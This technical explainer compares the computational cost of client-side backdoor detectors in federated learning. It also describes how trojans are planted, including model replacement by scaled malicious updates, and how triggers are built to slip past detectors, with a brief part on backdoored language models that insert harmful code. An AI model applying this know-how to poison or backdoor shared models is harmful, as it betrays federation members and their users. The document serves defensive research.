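# The computational cost of detecting trojans at inference time on federated learning clients

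## Trojans in federated learning and the places a defence can run

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until its input contains a secret pattern, the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. The clients, such as phones, sensors, hospitals or banks, each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server merges the results. Since all the clients then use the merged model, one malicious client can plant a trojan that reaches everyone. An inference-time detector is a defence that checks the model's inputs while the model is in use. In a federation, it normally runs on the client, which may be a phone on battery power or a sensor with very little memory. Whether such a device can spare the power and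 memory for the check depends on how the detector works, how often it has to run, and whether another defence could do the job elsewhere.

### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to sort US traffic signs into three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To simulate an attack, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training data. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

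The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class. Stamping a trigger onto an image has a simple formula:

x' = (1 − M)x + MP

Here x is the clean image as a grid of pixel values, P is a grid of the same size that holds the pattern, and M is a mask that is 1 where the sticker sits and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so x' takes its pixels from P under the sticker and from x everywhere else. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *DeTrigger* and describe the trojaned model f as one for which f(x) is the ordinary answer and f(x') is the attacker's.

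The same M and P work for almost any x. Adversarial examples, the better-known way to fool a classifier, usually have to be calculated separately for each image, whereas a trojan's owner can use the same printed sticker on different stop signs. Detectors also exploit this regularity. STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends other images into the input and raises an alarm if the prediction hardly changes.

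Some triggers do not fit the formula. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained image classifiers to label green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds. Such a "semantic" trigger works on unmodified pictures and has no fixed patch of pixels. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in photographs, so that the trigger blends with the face and the lighting. A detector that assumes a fixed M and P is at a disadvantage against triggers like these.

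The standard measure of the attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, count only inputs that do not already belong to that class. Otherwise, in a set of images where one in ten shows a bird, a model with no trojan would appear to have a success rate of about 10% for a "bird" trigger.

### One round, and where the attacker enters

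*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced federated learning as a series of rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz et al., 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps.

1. The server selects some of the eligible clients. Phones may count as eligible only when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
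2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. The resulting change in the model's parameters is its update.
4. The server combines the updates, by default as an average that gives more weight to clients with more data. It may do this under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows it only the sum.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

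A malicious client acts in the third step. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker completely controls one or a few clients, including their data, their training procedure, and the parameters they send back. The attacker can change tactics from round to round, but doesn't control the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients. The attacker can see the model because the server sends it to every selected client.

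Training on stickered images and sending back the result achieves little, since averaging with honest updates dilutes the trojan and later rounds erase it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore magnified the malicious update. Let G be the current shared model, N the number of clients in the federation, η the server's learning rate, and L the model that each selected client returns. The server computes

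new model = G + (η/N) × (sum of all L − G)

Late in training, the honest differences L − G roughly cancel out. An attacker who wants the new model to equal its own trojaned model X can then send G + (N/η)(X − G), because the server's factor of η/N undoes the scaling. With 100 clients and η = 1, the attacker multiplies its change by 100. In the experiments, one such update in a single round raised the trojan's success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The success rate then declined over the following rounds, quickly for some triggers and slowly for others.

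Whether model replacement is realistic is disputed. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it hard to carry out in real deployments and treats repeated poisoned updates from several clients as more plausible. A lone attacker's trojan may fade as training continues. Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration they measured, with average increases ranging from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Model replacement is thus the stronger attack, but slow poisoning by a group of clients is more typical. Both leave the client with a trojaned model and no sign of the trojan.

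Accuracy tests do not reveal a trojan because the test data lacks the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) concludes that test accuracy alone cannot separate a trojaned model from a clean one. The traffic-sign figures suggest a small qualification. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with a yellow square as the trigger, and to 76.3% with a picture of a bomb, although the averages changed much less. Someone could have noticed these drops by comparing the model with an honestly trained version, but a federation has no such version. Its honest clients also differ so much in their data that odd-looking local models are common.

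### Many small devices or a few institutions

Researchers distinguish cross-silo from cross-device federations. A cross-silo federation joins organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, that are almost always online and take part round after round. A cross-device federation joins phones or sensors. According to Avent and colleagues, it usually has a population of a million to ten billion devices and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, with the server selecting 50 to 5,000 devices for each round. Any one device will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those selected drop out before they finish.

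An attacker has better prospects in a federation of institutions than in one of phones. One compromised hospital in a group of ten contributes to every round, while one compromised phone among millions may never be selected. Institutions can also meet the computational demands of defence more easily. A hospital can run a detector on its own server, whereas *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes limits on computation and communication as stricter in cross-device federations.

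A detector that checks inputs has to run when the input arrives, for example when the owner points the camera at something with the battery at 20%. Training can wait until the phone is charging overnight. McMahan and colleagues had training in mind when they described computation on a modern phone as negligible compared with communication for many types of model, so work on cross-device training can understate the limits a phone places on a detector.

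### Three places for a defence

The server can screen updates before or during aggregation, which requires computation in every round for each update it examines. By Avent and colleagues' figures, training one cross-device model involves between 100,000 and 10 million devices, so spending one second on an update from each would take between 28 hours and 116 days of processor time. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods designed for a single model, which become computationally demanding when a server must assess many models each round. Screening on the server adds no computation for clients, but the server needs to see individual updates, and researchers disagree on whether it can. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, assume a trustworthy server that sees all updates unencrypted, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues expect secure aggregation to hide them.

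A defender can also inspect the finished model before anyone uses it, which takes computation once per model version. In cross-device systems, new versions are much rarer than training rounds, because the models that phones receive during training do not normally make live predictions, and users get a new version only after evaluation and a staged rollout. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, describe clients that keep updating a deployed model and may use it before it has converged, which would require far more frequent inspection. Since every client receives the same shared model, one capable machine could inspect it for all of them, provided that the clients trust the result and do not later adapt the model to their own data.

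The remaining place to run a defence is on the client during use, where an inference-time detector checks each input. This adds computation to every prediction for as long as the client uses the model. However, the client needs no access to anyone's updates, and it can keep using a suspect model for the inputs that pass. It also needs little prior knowledge. STRIP is designed for a defender who has never seen the trigger and has only a small set of clean samples, which most clients could take from their own data.

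Research on defences in federated learning has concentrated on the server. Of the 17 defences that BackFed implements, 16 run there, and its only category for clients covers changes to local training. Most detectors that check inputs were developed for centrally trained models. They transfer fairly easily to federated learning, since a deployed model makes predictions in the same way however it was trained, but they were not designed for a phone's limited computing resources.

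Which of the two client-side checks takes less computation depends on how much the client uses the model. Suppose that inspecting a version takes as much computation as I runs of the model, and that checking an input takes as much as k runs. Inspection takes less computation overall once the client makes more than I/k predictions with that version. If, for illustration, I is 100,000 and k is 10, the break-even point is 10,000 predictions. A security camera that classifies a frame every ten seconds reaches that number in a little over a day, while a plant-identification app that its owner opens five times a day needs more than five years.

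Trigger reconstruction can be used to check either a model or its inputs. It searches for a small pattern that forces the model's predictions into one class. Wang, Yao and colleagues developed the best-known version in *Neural Cleanse*. The search alone evaluates a model version as a whole, without examining live inputs. It becomes part of inference-time detection when the defender keeps the recovered trigger and uses it to check incoming inputs. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) tests this variant under the name Neural Cleanse Input Checking. The client then does a large computation to search each new model version and a small one to check the input at each prediction.

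### Units of cost and rates of error

The basic unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. Every prediction needs one, so a detector that adds ten multiplies the computation per prediction by eleven. Counting passes lets us compare detectors run on different hardware, though larger networks need more computation per pass.

Methods that search for a trigger also need backward passes. A backward pass works from the output back through the layers to compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if a parameter or a pixel changed. At each layer it does two calculations, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. Each is about the same size as the forward calculation, so a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. A search that leaves the parameters unchanged can skip the first calculation, so this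 estimate is somewhat high for trigger reconstruction.

Latency is the delay between an input's arrival and the answer. It need not grow in proportion to the number of passes, because a processor with spare capacity can run several at once. STRIP feeds all its altered copies to the model together for this reason. Peak memory is the most that the device must hold at any moment, including the model's parameters and the intermediate values of whatever is running. Processing ten copies together therefore multiplies the intermediate values by about ten. A backward pass also needs more memory than an ordinary prediction, because it must keep the intermediate values of every layer, which a prediction can discard as it goes. Energy, in joules, increases with the total amount of computation and the traffic to and from memory. Running the copies together saves time but still uses most of the energy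 that running them separately would, so a detector that is fast on a graphics card may drain a phone's battery.

In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues define a detector's false rejection rate as the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, and its false acceptance rate as the share of trojaned inputs it lets through. Other papers call these the false positive and false negative rates. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so a false acceptance rate means little without the false rejection rate at the same threshold.

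The false acceptance rate also caps the attack's success rate. If 1% of triggered inputs get past the detector, the attack can succeed on at most 1% of triggered inputs, however reliably the model responds to the trigger. False rejections burden honest users. A phone that classifies 1,000 clean images a day at a false rejection rate of 1% will raise about ten false alarms a day. Most owners will never encounter a trojaned input, so every alarm they see will be false.

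## Detectors that run the model on many altered copies of an input

In STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", Gao and colleagues blend other images into the input and check whether the model's prediction stays the same. The model has to run once for each blend, so the amount of computation depends mainly on how many blends it takes to tell a trojaned input from a clean one.

### How STRIP scores an input

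The simplest example uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The researchers stamped a square of nine pixels in the bottom-right corner of 600 training images, labelled those images "7" and trained a network on them together with clean digits. The network then classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of stamped digits as 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, the prediction varied, but it was always 7 when they did the same with a stamped 8.

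The detector has four steps.

1. Draw N clean images from a held-out set and blend each with the input, which gives N altered copies.
2. Run the model on all the copies and keep the probabilities it assigns to the classes.
3. Compute the entropy of each copy's probabilities and average the N results.
4. Flag the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

For the nth copy, with yᵢ the probability of class i, the entropy is

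Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the score of the input is

H = (1/N) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N)

The entropy of the model's prediction on a copy is 0 bits when the model puts all its probability on one class, 1 bit when it splits the probability evenly between two, and 3.32 bits when it spreads it evenly over ten.

This formula does not quite match the explanation with the digits, because it measures how widely the model spreads probability across classes for each copy, not whether its predictions differ between copies. If the model gave one blend a 100% probability of being a 3 and another a 100% probability of being a 5, both entropies would be zero, and STRIP would flag the input despite the different predictions. The method works because the model usually spreads probability over several classes when it is given a blend of two clean pictures. The spread seems to be smaller for digits than for photographs.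 Clean inputs scored on average about 0.19 on MNIST, 0.53 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and about 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

The threshold has to come from clean inputs alone. Gao and colleagues score a set of clean inputs, assume the scores are normally distributed, and set the threshold at the percentile equal to the false rejection rate they will accept. For a rate of 1%, that is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation was 0.30, which puts the threshold at 0.27, close to the 0.28 they report. The normal distribution is only an approximation. With the square trigger on MNIST, a false rejection rate of 0.05% would require a negative threshold, but entropy is never negative.

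The threshold is specific to one model, so a client in a federation has to set it again for each new version. Scoring 2,000 clean images with ten copies each takes 20,000 forward passes. A client with fewer images runs fewer passes but estimates the lowest percentile less reliably.

### Error rates with a hundred copies

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of dataset and trigger, using N = 100 altered copies of each input and 2,000 clean and 2,000 trojaned inputs per combination. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP let through no trojaned inputs on GTSRB, on CIFAR-10 with either of two triggers, or on MNIST with a heart-shaped trigger. It let through 1.85% on MNIST with a square trigger, despite the paper's claim that the rate always stays below 1%. Raising the false rejection rate to 3% reduced this to 0.75%. The zeros are also uncertain, because a detector that misses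 0.15% of trojaned inputs would still catch all 2,000 about one time in twenty.

STRIP made no errors on a trigger that covered the whole image, a Hello Kitty picture at 70% transparency. SentiNet, which looks for a small suspicious region, is less effective against triggers of that size. With a trigger that was 90% transparent and almost invisible, STRIP missed 0.10% of the trojaned inputs at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

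The size of the network mattered more. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared an eight-layer network with a smaller one that had two convolutional layers and classified only about 70% of clean images correctly. At a 1% false rejection rate, STRIP missed 0.6% of trojaned inputs on the smaller network and none on the larger. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that if a client shrinks its model to free up computation for the extra copies, it will detect somewhat fewer trojaned inputs.

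### The cost of N + 1 forward passes

STRIP needs N + 1 forward passes, one for the input and one for each of its N altered copies. That makes 11 passes with N = 10 and 101 with N = 100. The blending that produces the copies adds very little computation.

Gao and colleagues found that running STRIP with N = 10 took only 1.32 times as long as one ordinary prediction. They timed it on a Tesla K80, a data-centre graphics card, using a 20-layer network for traffic signs. Making the ten copies took 0.1 ms and predicting them took 6.025 ms, for a total of 6.125 ms, compared with 4.63 ms for an ordinary prediction.

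The K80 ran the ten copies as a batch, and a small network processing one 32 × 32 image leaves most of the card idle. A straight line through the two timings gives a fixed delay of about 4.5 ms per batch plus only 0.15 ms per image. Two points are not much to extrapolate from, but on that line a single batch of 100 copies would take about 21 ms including the blending, or four and a half times as long as an ordinary prediction.

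The figure of 1.32 compares detection alone with inference alone. If the client processes the original input in the same batch as its copies, the total time stays close to 1.32 times the undefended time. If it runs detection first and then makes the ordinary prediction, the total is 10.755 ms, or 2.32 times the undefended time. A processor with no spare parallelism must process the copies one at a time, so its delay approaches 11 times that of a single prediction. Many small devices are closer to such a processor than to the K80.

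The published error rates also come from a different setting than the timing, with 100 copies instead of ten. Gao and colleagues did test fewer copies on the traffic-sign network, and with about ten, every trojaned input still scored lower than every clean one. That supports using ten copies for one dataset and one trigger.

To choose N for another model, they suggest increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops falling noticeably. Clean scores vary partly because some images are easier to classify than others, and partly because each input is blended with a different random set of images. Averaging over more copies reduces only the second source of variation. Its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of N, so going from ten copies to a hundred takes ten times the computation and cuts this noise by a factor of about three. Because the rule uses only clean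 inputs, the client cannot use it to estimate how many trojaned inputs a smaller N would let through.

### Text and sound

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA. For audio, STRIP-ViTA adds another recording to the input. Sentences cannot be superimposed the way images can, so for text it replaces a random 70% of the words with words that are frequent in another text and rare elsewhere. It calculates the entropy score the same way as STRIP.

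At this rate of replacement, each trigger word survives in three out of ten copies. The trigger for film reviews had seven words in fixed positions, so an average copy keeps about two of them. Detection therefore seems to require that a fragment of the trigger be enough to sway the model. Consistent with this, the researchers found that STRIP-ViTA generally missed fewer trojaned inputs as they lengthened a trigger from one word to fifteen.

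The table gives results for three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, sorting consumer complaints into ten categories, and recognising spoken digits. Two of the classifiers are LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The error rates come from tests with 100 copies, but the timings come from runs with the smaller numbers of copies shown.

| Task and network | Missed at 3% false rejections | Missed at 1% false rejections | Copies in timing | Ordinary inference | Detection |
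|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.05% | 7.10% | 20 | 11.77 ms | 49.33 ms |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% | 20 | 83.56 ms | 117.8 ms |
| Spoken digits, convolutional | 5.30% | 7.10% | 10 | 1.58 ms | 2.56 ms |

Trojans are harder to detect in text and audio than in images. On complaints, cutting the false rejection rate from 3% to 1% raises the share of missed inputs more than fivefold. A convolutional network for the same complaints did better, with 0.15% missed at the 3% rate and 6.10% at the 1% rate. The film reviews have only two classes, so STRIP-ViTA needed to take replacement words only from reviews of the class opposite to the model's first prediction. At a 3% false rejection rate, it missed 2.05% of inputs this way, compared with 10.3% when the words came from reviews of either class. This adds delay, because the first prediction has to finish before the detector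 can make the copies.

The number of forward passes also poorly predicts delay on a graphics card. Both LSTM classifiers processed 20 copies, but detection took 4.2 times as long as ordinary inference for the film reviews and 1.4 times as long for the complaints.

STRIP can work with blending images unrelated to the model's task, which helps clients with little data of their own. Gao and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model with traffic signs as the blending images, and a traffic-sign model with CIFAR-10 photographs, and STRIP made no errors in either test. The blending images only have to disturb the input, so a phone could receive a standard set with the app. A hundred colour images of 32 × 32 pixels take up about 300 kilobytes uncompressed. The client still needs clean inputs of the kind it normally sees to set the threshold.

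### Triggers that blending hides

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on nearly every input. An attacker can break this assumption with a source-class-specific trojan, which responds to the trigger only on images from certain classes. To build one, the attacker also stamps the trigger on training images from other classes and leaves their labels correct, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger on them.

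In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues trained such a trojan on CIFAR-10. The trigger turned seven source classes, including aeroplanes, cats and frogs, into "horse" with a success rate of 98.20%, but it succeeded on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of lorries. Clean and trojaned inputs still had different score distributions, but a defender would need trojaned samples to set a threshold from that difference. The paper lists the attack as an open problem. This trojan is probably hard to detect because it needs both the trigger and the features of a source class, and blending in another picture weakens those features.

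They expect the attack to be harder in federated learning, because a malicious client cannot alter images of classes that belong to other clients. This is weak protection, since a malicious client can add pictures of the missing classes from a public dataset.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, measured how far STRIP's performance drops using the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Against source-class-specific trojans, STRIP scored 0.617 on CIFAR-10 and 0.601 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. It did no better than chance against WaNet, a trojan whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image (0.475 on CIFAR-10), or against ISSBA, which hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image (0.498).

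Even for simple patches, STRIP's results vary more than its original experiments suggest. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.989 for STRIP on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, the patch attack of Gu and colleagues. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.790 for the same attack and dataset with a different network. Part of the gap may come from the strength of the trojan, which had a success rate of 95% in Liu and colleagues' model, at least 97.7% in Guo and colleagues' models and 100% in the original STRIP experiments. Strength cannot explain the whole gap, because on Tiny ImageNet Liu and colleagues' patch trojan succeeded almost every time and STRIP still reached only 0.852.

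Weaker trojans are a particular concern in federated learning because a trojan can fade over the rounds after the attacker stops contributing. When Gao and colleagues tested STRIP-ViTA on a publicly available trojaned model with an attack success rate of 97.44%, it missed 7.30% of triggered inputs at a false rejection rate of 3%. Some of the missed inputs are harmless, since a trigger that fails to change the prediction tends to leave the entropy high. In the audio tests, excluding such inputs lowered the share missed from 5.30% to 3.55%.

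An attacker who knows which detector the clients use can also train the trojan to evade it, though this often makes the attack less reliable or easier to notice.

### SCALE-UP and TeCo

Later detectors also run the model repeatedly but alter the input differently. SCALE-UP, by Guo and colleagues, multiplies every pixel value by a constant. Their example, with pixel values between 0 and 1, uses the factors 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and sets any result above 1 to 1. SCALE-UP flags the input if the share of these brightened copies that keep the original's label exceeds a threshold. This takes five extra forward passes, six in all. Unlike STRIP, which needs the probabilities, SCALE-UP uses only the predicted labels.

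Multiplying an image's colour values by 11 and capping them at 1 turns every value above about 0.09 into 1, so an ordinary photograph loses most of its detail and the model tends to change its answer. A patch in pure black, white or yellow does not change, because its values are already 0 or 1. The unchanged patch cannot explain why the method also works on invisible triggers. Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the trojaned examples so thoroughly that even distorted versions lead to the target class. They support this with a proof for a simplified model in which about half of the training data is trojaned, a far larger share than in their experiments.

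On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP reached an average AUROC of 0.928 over six attacks, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. It scored 0.918 on WaNet, 0.945 on ISSBA and 0.971 on source-class-specific trojans. The check made predictions take about 5% longer when an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card ran all the copies in one batch. A device that runs the copies one after another would need about six times as long.

SCALE-UP needs six passes instead of eleven or 101, but its five altered copies allow only six possible scores, from none matching to all matching, so the client cannot fine-tune the threshold. If 4% of clean images keep their label in all five copies, no useful threshold brings the false rejection rate below 4%. A second version of SCALE-UP adjusts the score for the predicted class, since some classes withstand brightening better than others. It needs about 100 clean images per class, which comes to 6,000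 forward passes per model version for ten classes and 120,000 for 200. On CIFAR-10, this adjustment raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933. Guo and colleagues also warn that SCALE-UP may fail on simple tasks such as MNIST and GTSRB, where the model may keep its predictions on brightened clean images too. GTSRB consists of traffic signs, the standard example of a trojan's danger.

Liu and colleagues designed TeCo for a client that has neither clean data nor access to the model's probabilities. It applies 15 common kinds of image damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. For each kind, TeCo raises the severity until the predicted label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. A clean image's label tends to change at similar levels for all kinds of damage. A trigger may keep working at every level of some kinds and stop working at the lowest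 level of others, so the levels for an image with a trigger are more spread out. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 levels.

Suppose a clean image changes label at level 3 for eight kinds of damage and at level 4 for the other seven. The standard deviation is 0.5, and the check takes 53 forward passes, including the original prediction. If a triggered image changes label at level 1 for seven kinds and never changes for the other eight, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the check takes 48 passes. The number of passes can range from 16 to 76 depending on the input, so the delay varies too. Stopping early also limits batching, because the result at one level determines whether the next is needed. The device can run the 15 kinds in parallel, but it must run the levels in sequence, in up to five steps. Running all 75 copies at once would avoid that wait but would always require the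 full computation.

TeCo's extra passes make its results more consistent. Its AUROC averaged 0.943 over seven attacks, five datasets and several networks, and it varied much less from attack to attack than STRIP's did. Some scores were much lower, such as 0.682 against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT-xs, a network designed for phones. Using a single severity level reduces the number of passes to 16. Liu and colleagues found that detection remained good with fewer levels, though it improved as they added more. Relying on one kind of damage worked poorly, so they name the amount of computation as TeCo's main limitation.

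| Detector | Altered copies | Forward passes | Output it needs | Clean data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, as timed | 10 | 11 | Probabilities | For blending and threshold |
| STRIP, as tested for errors | 100 | 101 | Probabilities | For blending and threshold |
| SCALE-UP | 5 | 6 | Label | Optional |
| TeCo | 15 to 75 | 16 to 76 | Label | Optional, for threshold |

A detector with an average AUROC above 0.9 can still miss many trojaned inputs at a false rejection rate that users would tolerate. If clean and trojaned scores both followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would miss about 60% of trojaned inputs at a false rejection rate of 1%. Real scores are distributed differently, so this figure is only a rough guide. Setting a threshold without data is harder still. When Liu and colleagues fixed the threshold at 1 for every model and attack, TeCo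 correctly classified about 79% of inputs in a roughly even mix of clean and trojaned images.

### When the model writes its answer

The text classifiers in the STRIP-ViTA tests need only one forward pass per input, whereas a generative language model needs one for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A detector that compares complete replies therefore has to run a forward pass for every token of the reply to each altered prompt. For 200-token replies, 20 altered prompts would require about 4,000 forward passes, on top of the 200 for the original reply.

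Batching helps here too, because the device can read the model's parameters from memory once and use them to generate the next token of all 20 replies. But each reply needs its own store of intermediate values, which grows with every token. If the model already nearly fills a phone's memory, the stores for 20 simultaneous replies may not fit.

The score would also have to change, because STRIP computes entropy over a fixed list of classes. Two replies can mean the same thing in different words, so a detector would need some way to compare them, possibly another model. Replacing 70% of the words in a prompt would also destroy most instructions, so clean and trojaned prompts might both produce confused replies. SCALE-UP and TeCo alter pixels and have no direct equivalent for text.

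The detector needs less computation when the model only has to choose from a short list, such as when it labels a message as spam or not spam. It can then compare the probabilities of the first token and skip the rest of the reply. That brings the count back to N + 1 passes, although each must process a whole prompt. The first token would not reveal an attack that makes the model insert a harmful line of code halfway through a long answer. To catch that attack by comparing replies to the altered copies, the client would have to generate each reply at least as far as that line.

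## Detectors that cut out and repair suspicious parts of an input

A sticker on a stop sign covers only a small part of the image but determines the prediction. STRIP disturbs the whole image, but a defender who can find the suspicious part doesn't need to. Two defences, SentiNet and Februus, find it with Grad-CAM, a method for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. SentiNet then cuts the part out and tests it on other images, while Februus paints over it and classifies the repaired image.

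### How Grad-CAM finds the region behind a prediction

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned feature, such as a curved edge, appears at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016) combines the maps of the last convolutional layer into a single heatmap for the predicted class. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of map k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions in a map, and y the score of the predicted class before the network converts scores into probabilities. Each map gets a weight

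αₖ = (1/Z) × (sum over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

and the heatmap is

H(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …)

The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) measures how much the class score y would rise if feature k were slightly stronger at position (i, j). Even a prominent feature gets a weight near zero if the class score barely depends on it. In an image with a trigger, the hottest area of the heatmap is usually the trigger.

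The heatmap is much coarser than the image. The CIFAR-10 network in the Februus experiments has 8 × 8 maps at its last convolutional layer, so each heatmap cell covers 4 × 4 pixels of a 32 × 32 image.

Grad-CAM needs gradients because a forward pass shows which features are present but not which of them the class score depends on. The backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, so it is short and the device need not keep the intermediate values of earlier layers. The software still has to compute derivatives, which many programs for running models on small devices cannot do. Some networks do not need this capability. For example, a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, averages each final map and feeds the averages into one linear layer. The client can then calculate the derivative by reading the class's weight for that map from the model's parameters and dividing it by Z.

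### SentiNet tests the region on other images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that a trigger works on almost any image. Cutting the trigger out and pasting it onto a clean image should make the model give that image the same prediction as the original. The method has six steps.

1. Run the model on the input and record the predicted class.
2. Divide the image into segments by colour, texture and shape, run the model on the segments, and keep the classes it predicts most confidently.
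3. Compute a heatmap for each of these classes and keep the area above 15% of the maximum. Remove from the predicted class's area whatever overlaps with another class's area.
4. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean test images and count how many the model now assigns to the predicted class.
5. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same images and average the model's confidence.
6. Flag the input if the two numbers together are unusually high compared with those of clean inputs.

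The subtraction in the third step matters because Grad-CAM often highlights more than the trigger. On a trojaned face-recognition network, the heatmap also covered the person's face. SentiNet missed 12.23% of triggered faces without the subtraction and 0.82% with it.

The fifth step uses noise to control for the size of the cut-out. A cut-out that covers most of a picture will change the prediction whatever it contains. If the model remains confident when noise covers the same area, the cut-out is too small to have changed the prediction just by hiding the picture, so its contents must be responsible.

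SentiNet wrongly flagged 0.25% of clean faces. It did worse on stop signs with a yellow flower as the trigger, where it caught about 85% of trojaned inputs and wrongly flagged 13.10% of clean ones. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the sign classifier's coarser heatmaps and to the low resolution of the sign images, some of which measured only 30 × 30 pixels. A client with a cheap camera would often have similarly low-resolution images.

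### What SentiNet computes for each input

In the timed version, SentiNet tests three candidate regions. Each region needs 100 images with the region pasted in and another 100 with noise, for a total of 600 forward passes. The original prediction and the run on the segments bring the total to about 602, and the three heatmaps add three short backward passes. STRIP with ten copies needs 11 forward passes.

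As with STRIP, the client has to set SentiNet's threshold again for each model version. Scoring 100 clean images for this takes about 60,000 forward passes.

Chou and colleagues timed the steps on a Tesla K80 with VGG-16, a large image classifier with 16 layers.

| Step | Time for one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 2.5 s | 1 | 2.5 s |
| Dividing the image into segments | 2.25 s | 1 | 2.25 s |
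| Running the model on the segments | 2.5 s | 1 | 2.5 s |
| Heatmap | 0.35 s | 3 | 1.05 s |
| Batch of 100 test images | 2.5 s | 6 | 15 s |

The steps take 23.3 seconds in total when run one after another. With enough hardware to run independent steps in parallel, the total falls to 7.6 seconds, about three times the 2.5 seconds of an ordinary prediction. The paper reports this factor of three as SentiNet's overhead.

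The threefold figure is misleading for a client. A forward pass took 2.5 seconds whether the batch held one image or 100, which suggests that most of that time was a fixed delay rather than the network's computation. Elsewhere, Chou and colleagues write that SentiNet raises inference time from milliseconds to several seconds, far more than threefold. They also estimate that testing the images in parallel takes 100 times the memory of ordinary inference. That multiple applies only to the intermediate values, but it still rules out most small devices.

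### Februus repairs the image

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is designed for systems that cannot discard an input. A car, for example, must still recognise a stop sign after detecting a trigger on it. Februus therefore treats the most influential region of every image as a possible trigger and replaces it, without first deciding whether the image is trojaned.

First, the model classifies the image and Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for the predicted class. Februus then covers the hottest region with a box of neutral colour. The defender sets the sensitivity in advance so that Februus removes as large a region as possible while accuracy on test images falls by less than two percentage points. Next, a second network, the generator, fills the box with plausible content from the surrounding picture. Finally, the original model, which still contains the trojan, classifies the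 repaired image with the trigger removed.

Filling the region matters because covering it alone reduced accuracy by as much as 10%. To train the generator, Doan and colleagues covered random areas of ordinary images and penalised the difference between the filled area and the original. They trained it against two other networks, called discriminators, which learn to distinguish filled images from real ones. One discriminator receives the whole image and the other receives the filled area. The client doesn't need either discriminator after training.

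This training is done once for each task, since a generator that has learned to complete faces is of little use for traffic signs. It requires no labels but many images. The training sets ranged from 4,591 Belgian traffic signs to 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The generator does not depend on the classifier, so a federation could keep using it as the shared model changes and adjust only the sensitivity setting. The server could train the generator on public images and send it out, so phones would not have to train it. Training it on the clients' own pictures through federated learning would be riskier, because a malicious client could tamper with the generator too. Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to its training.

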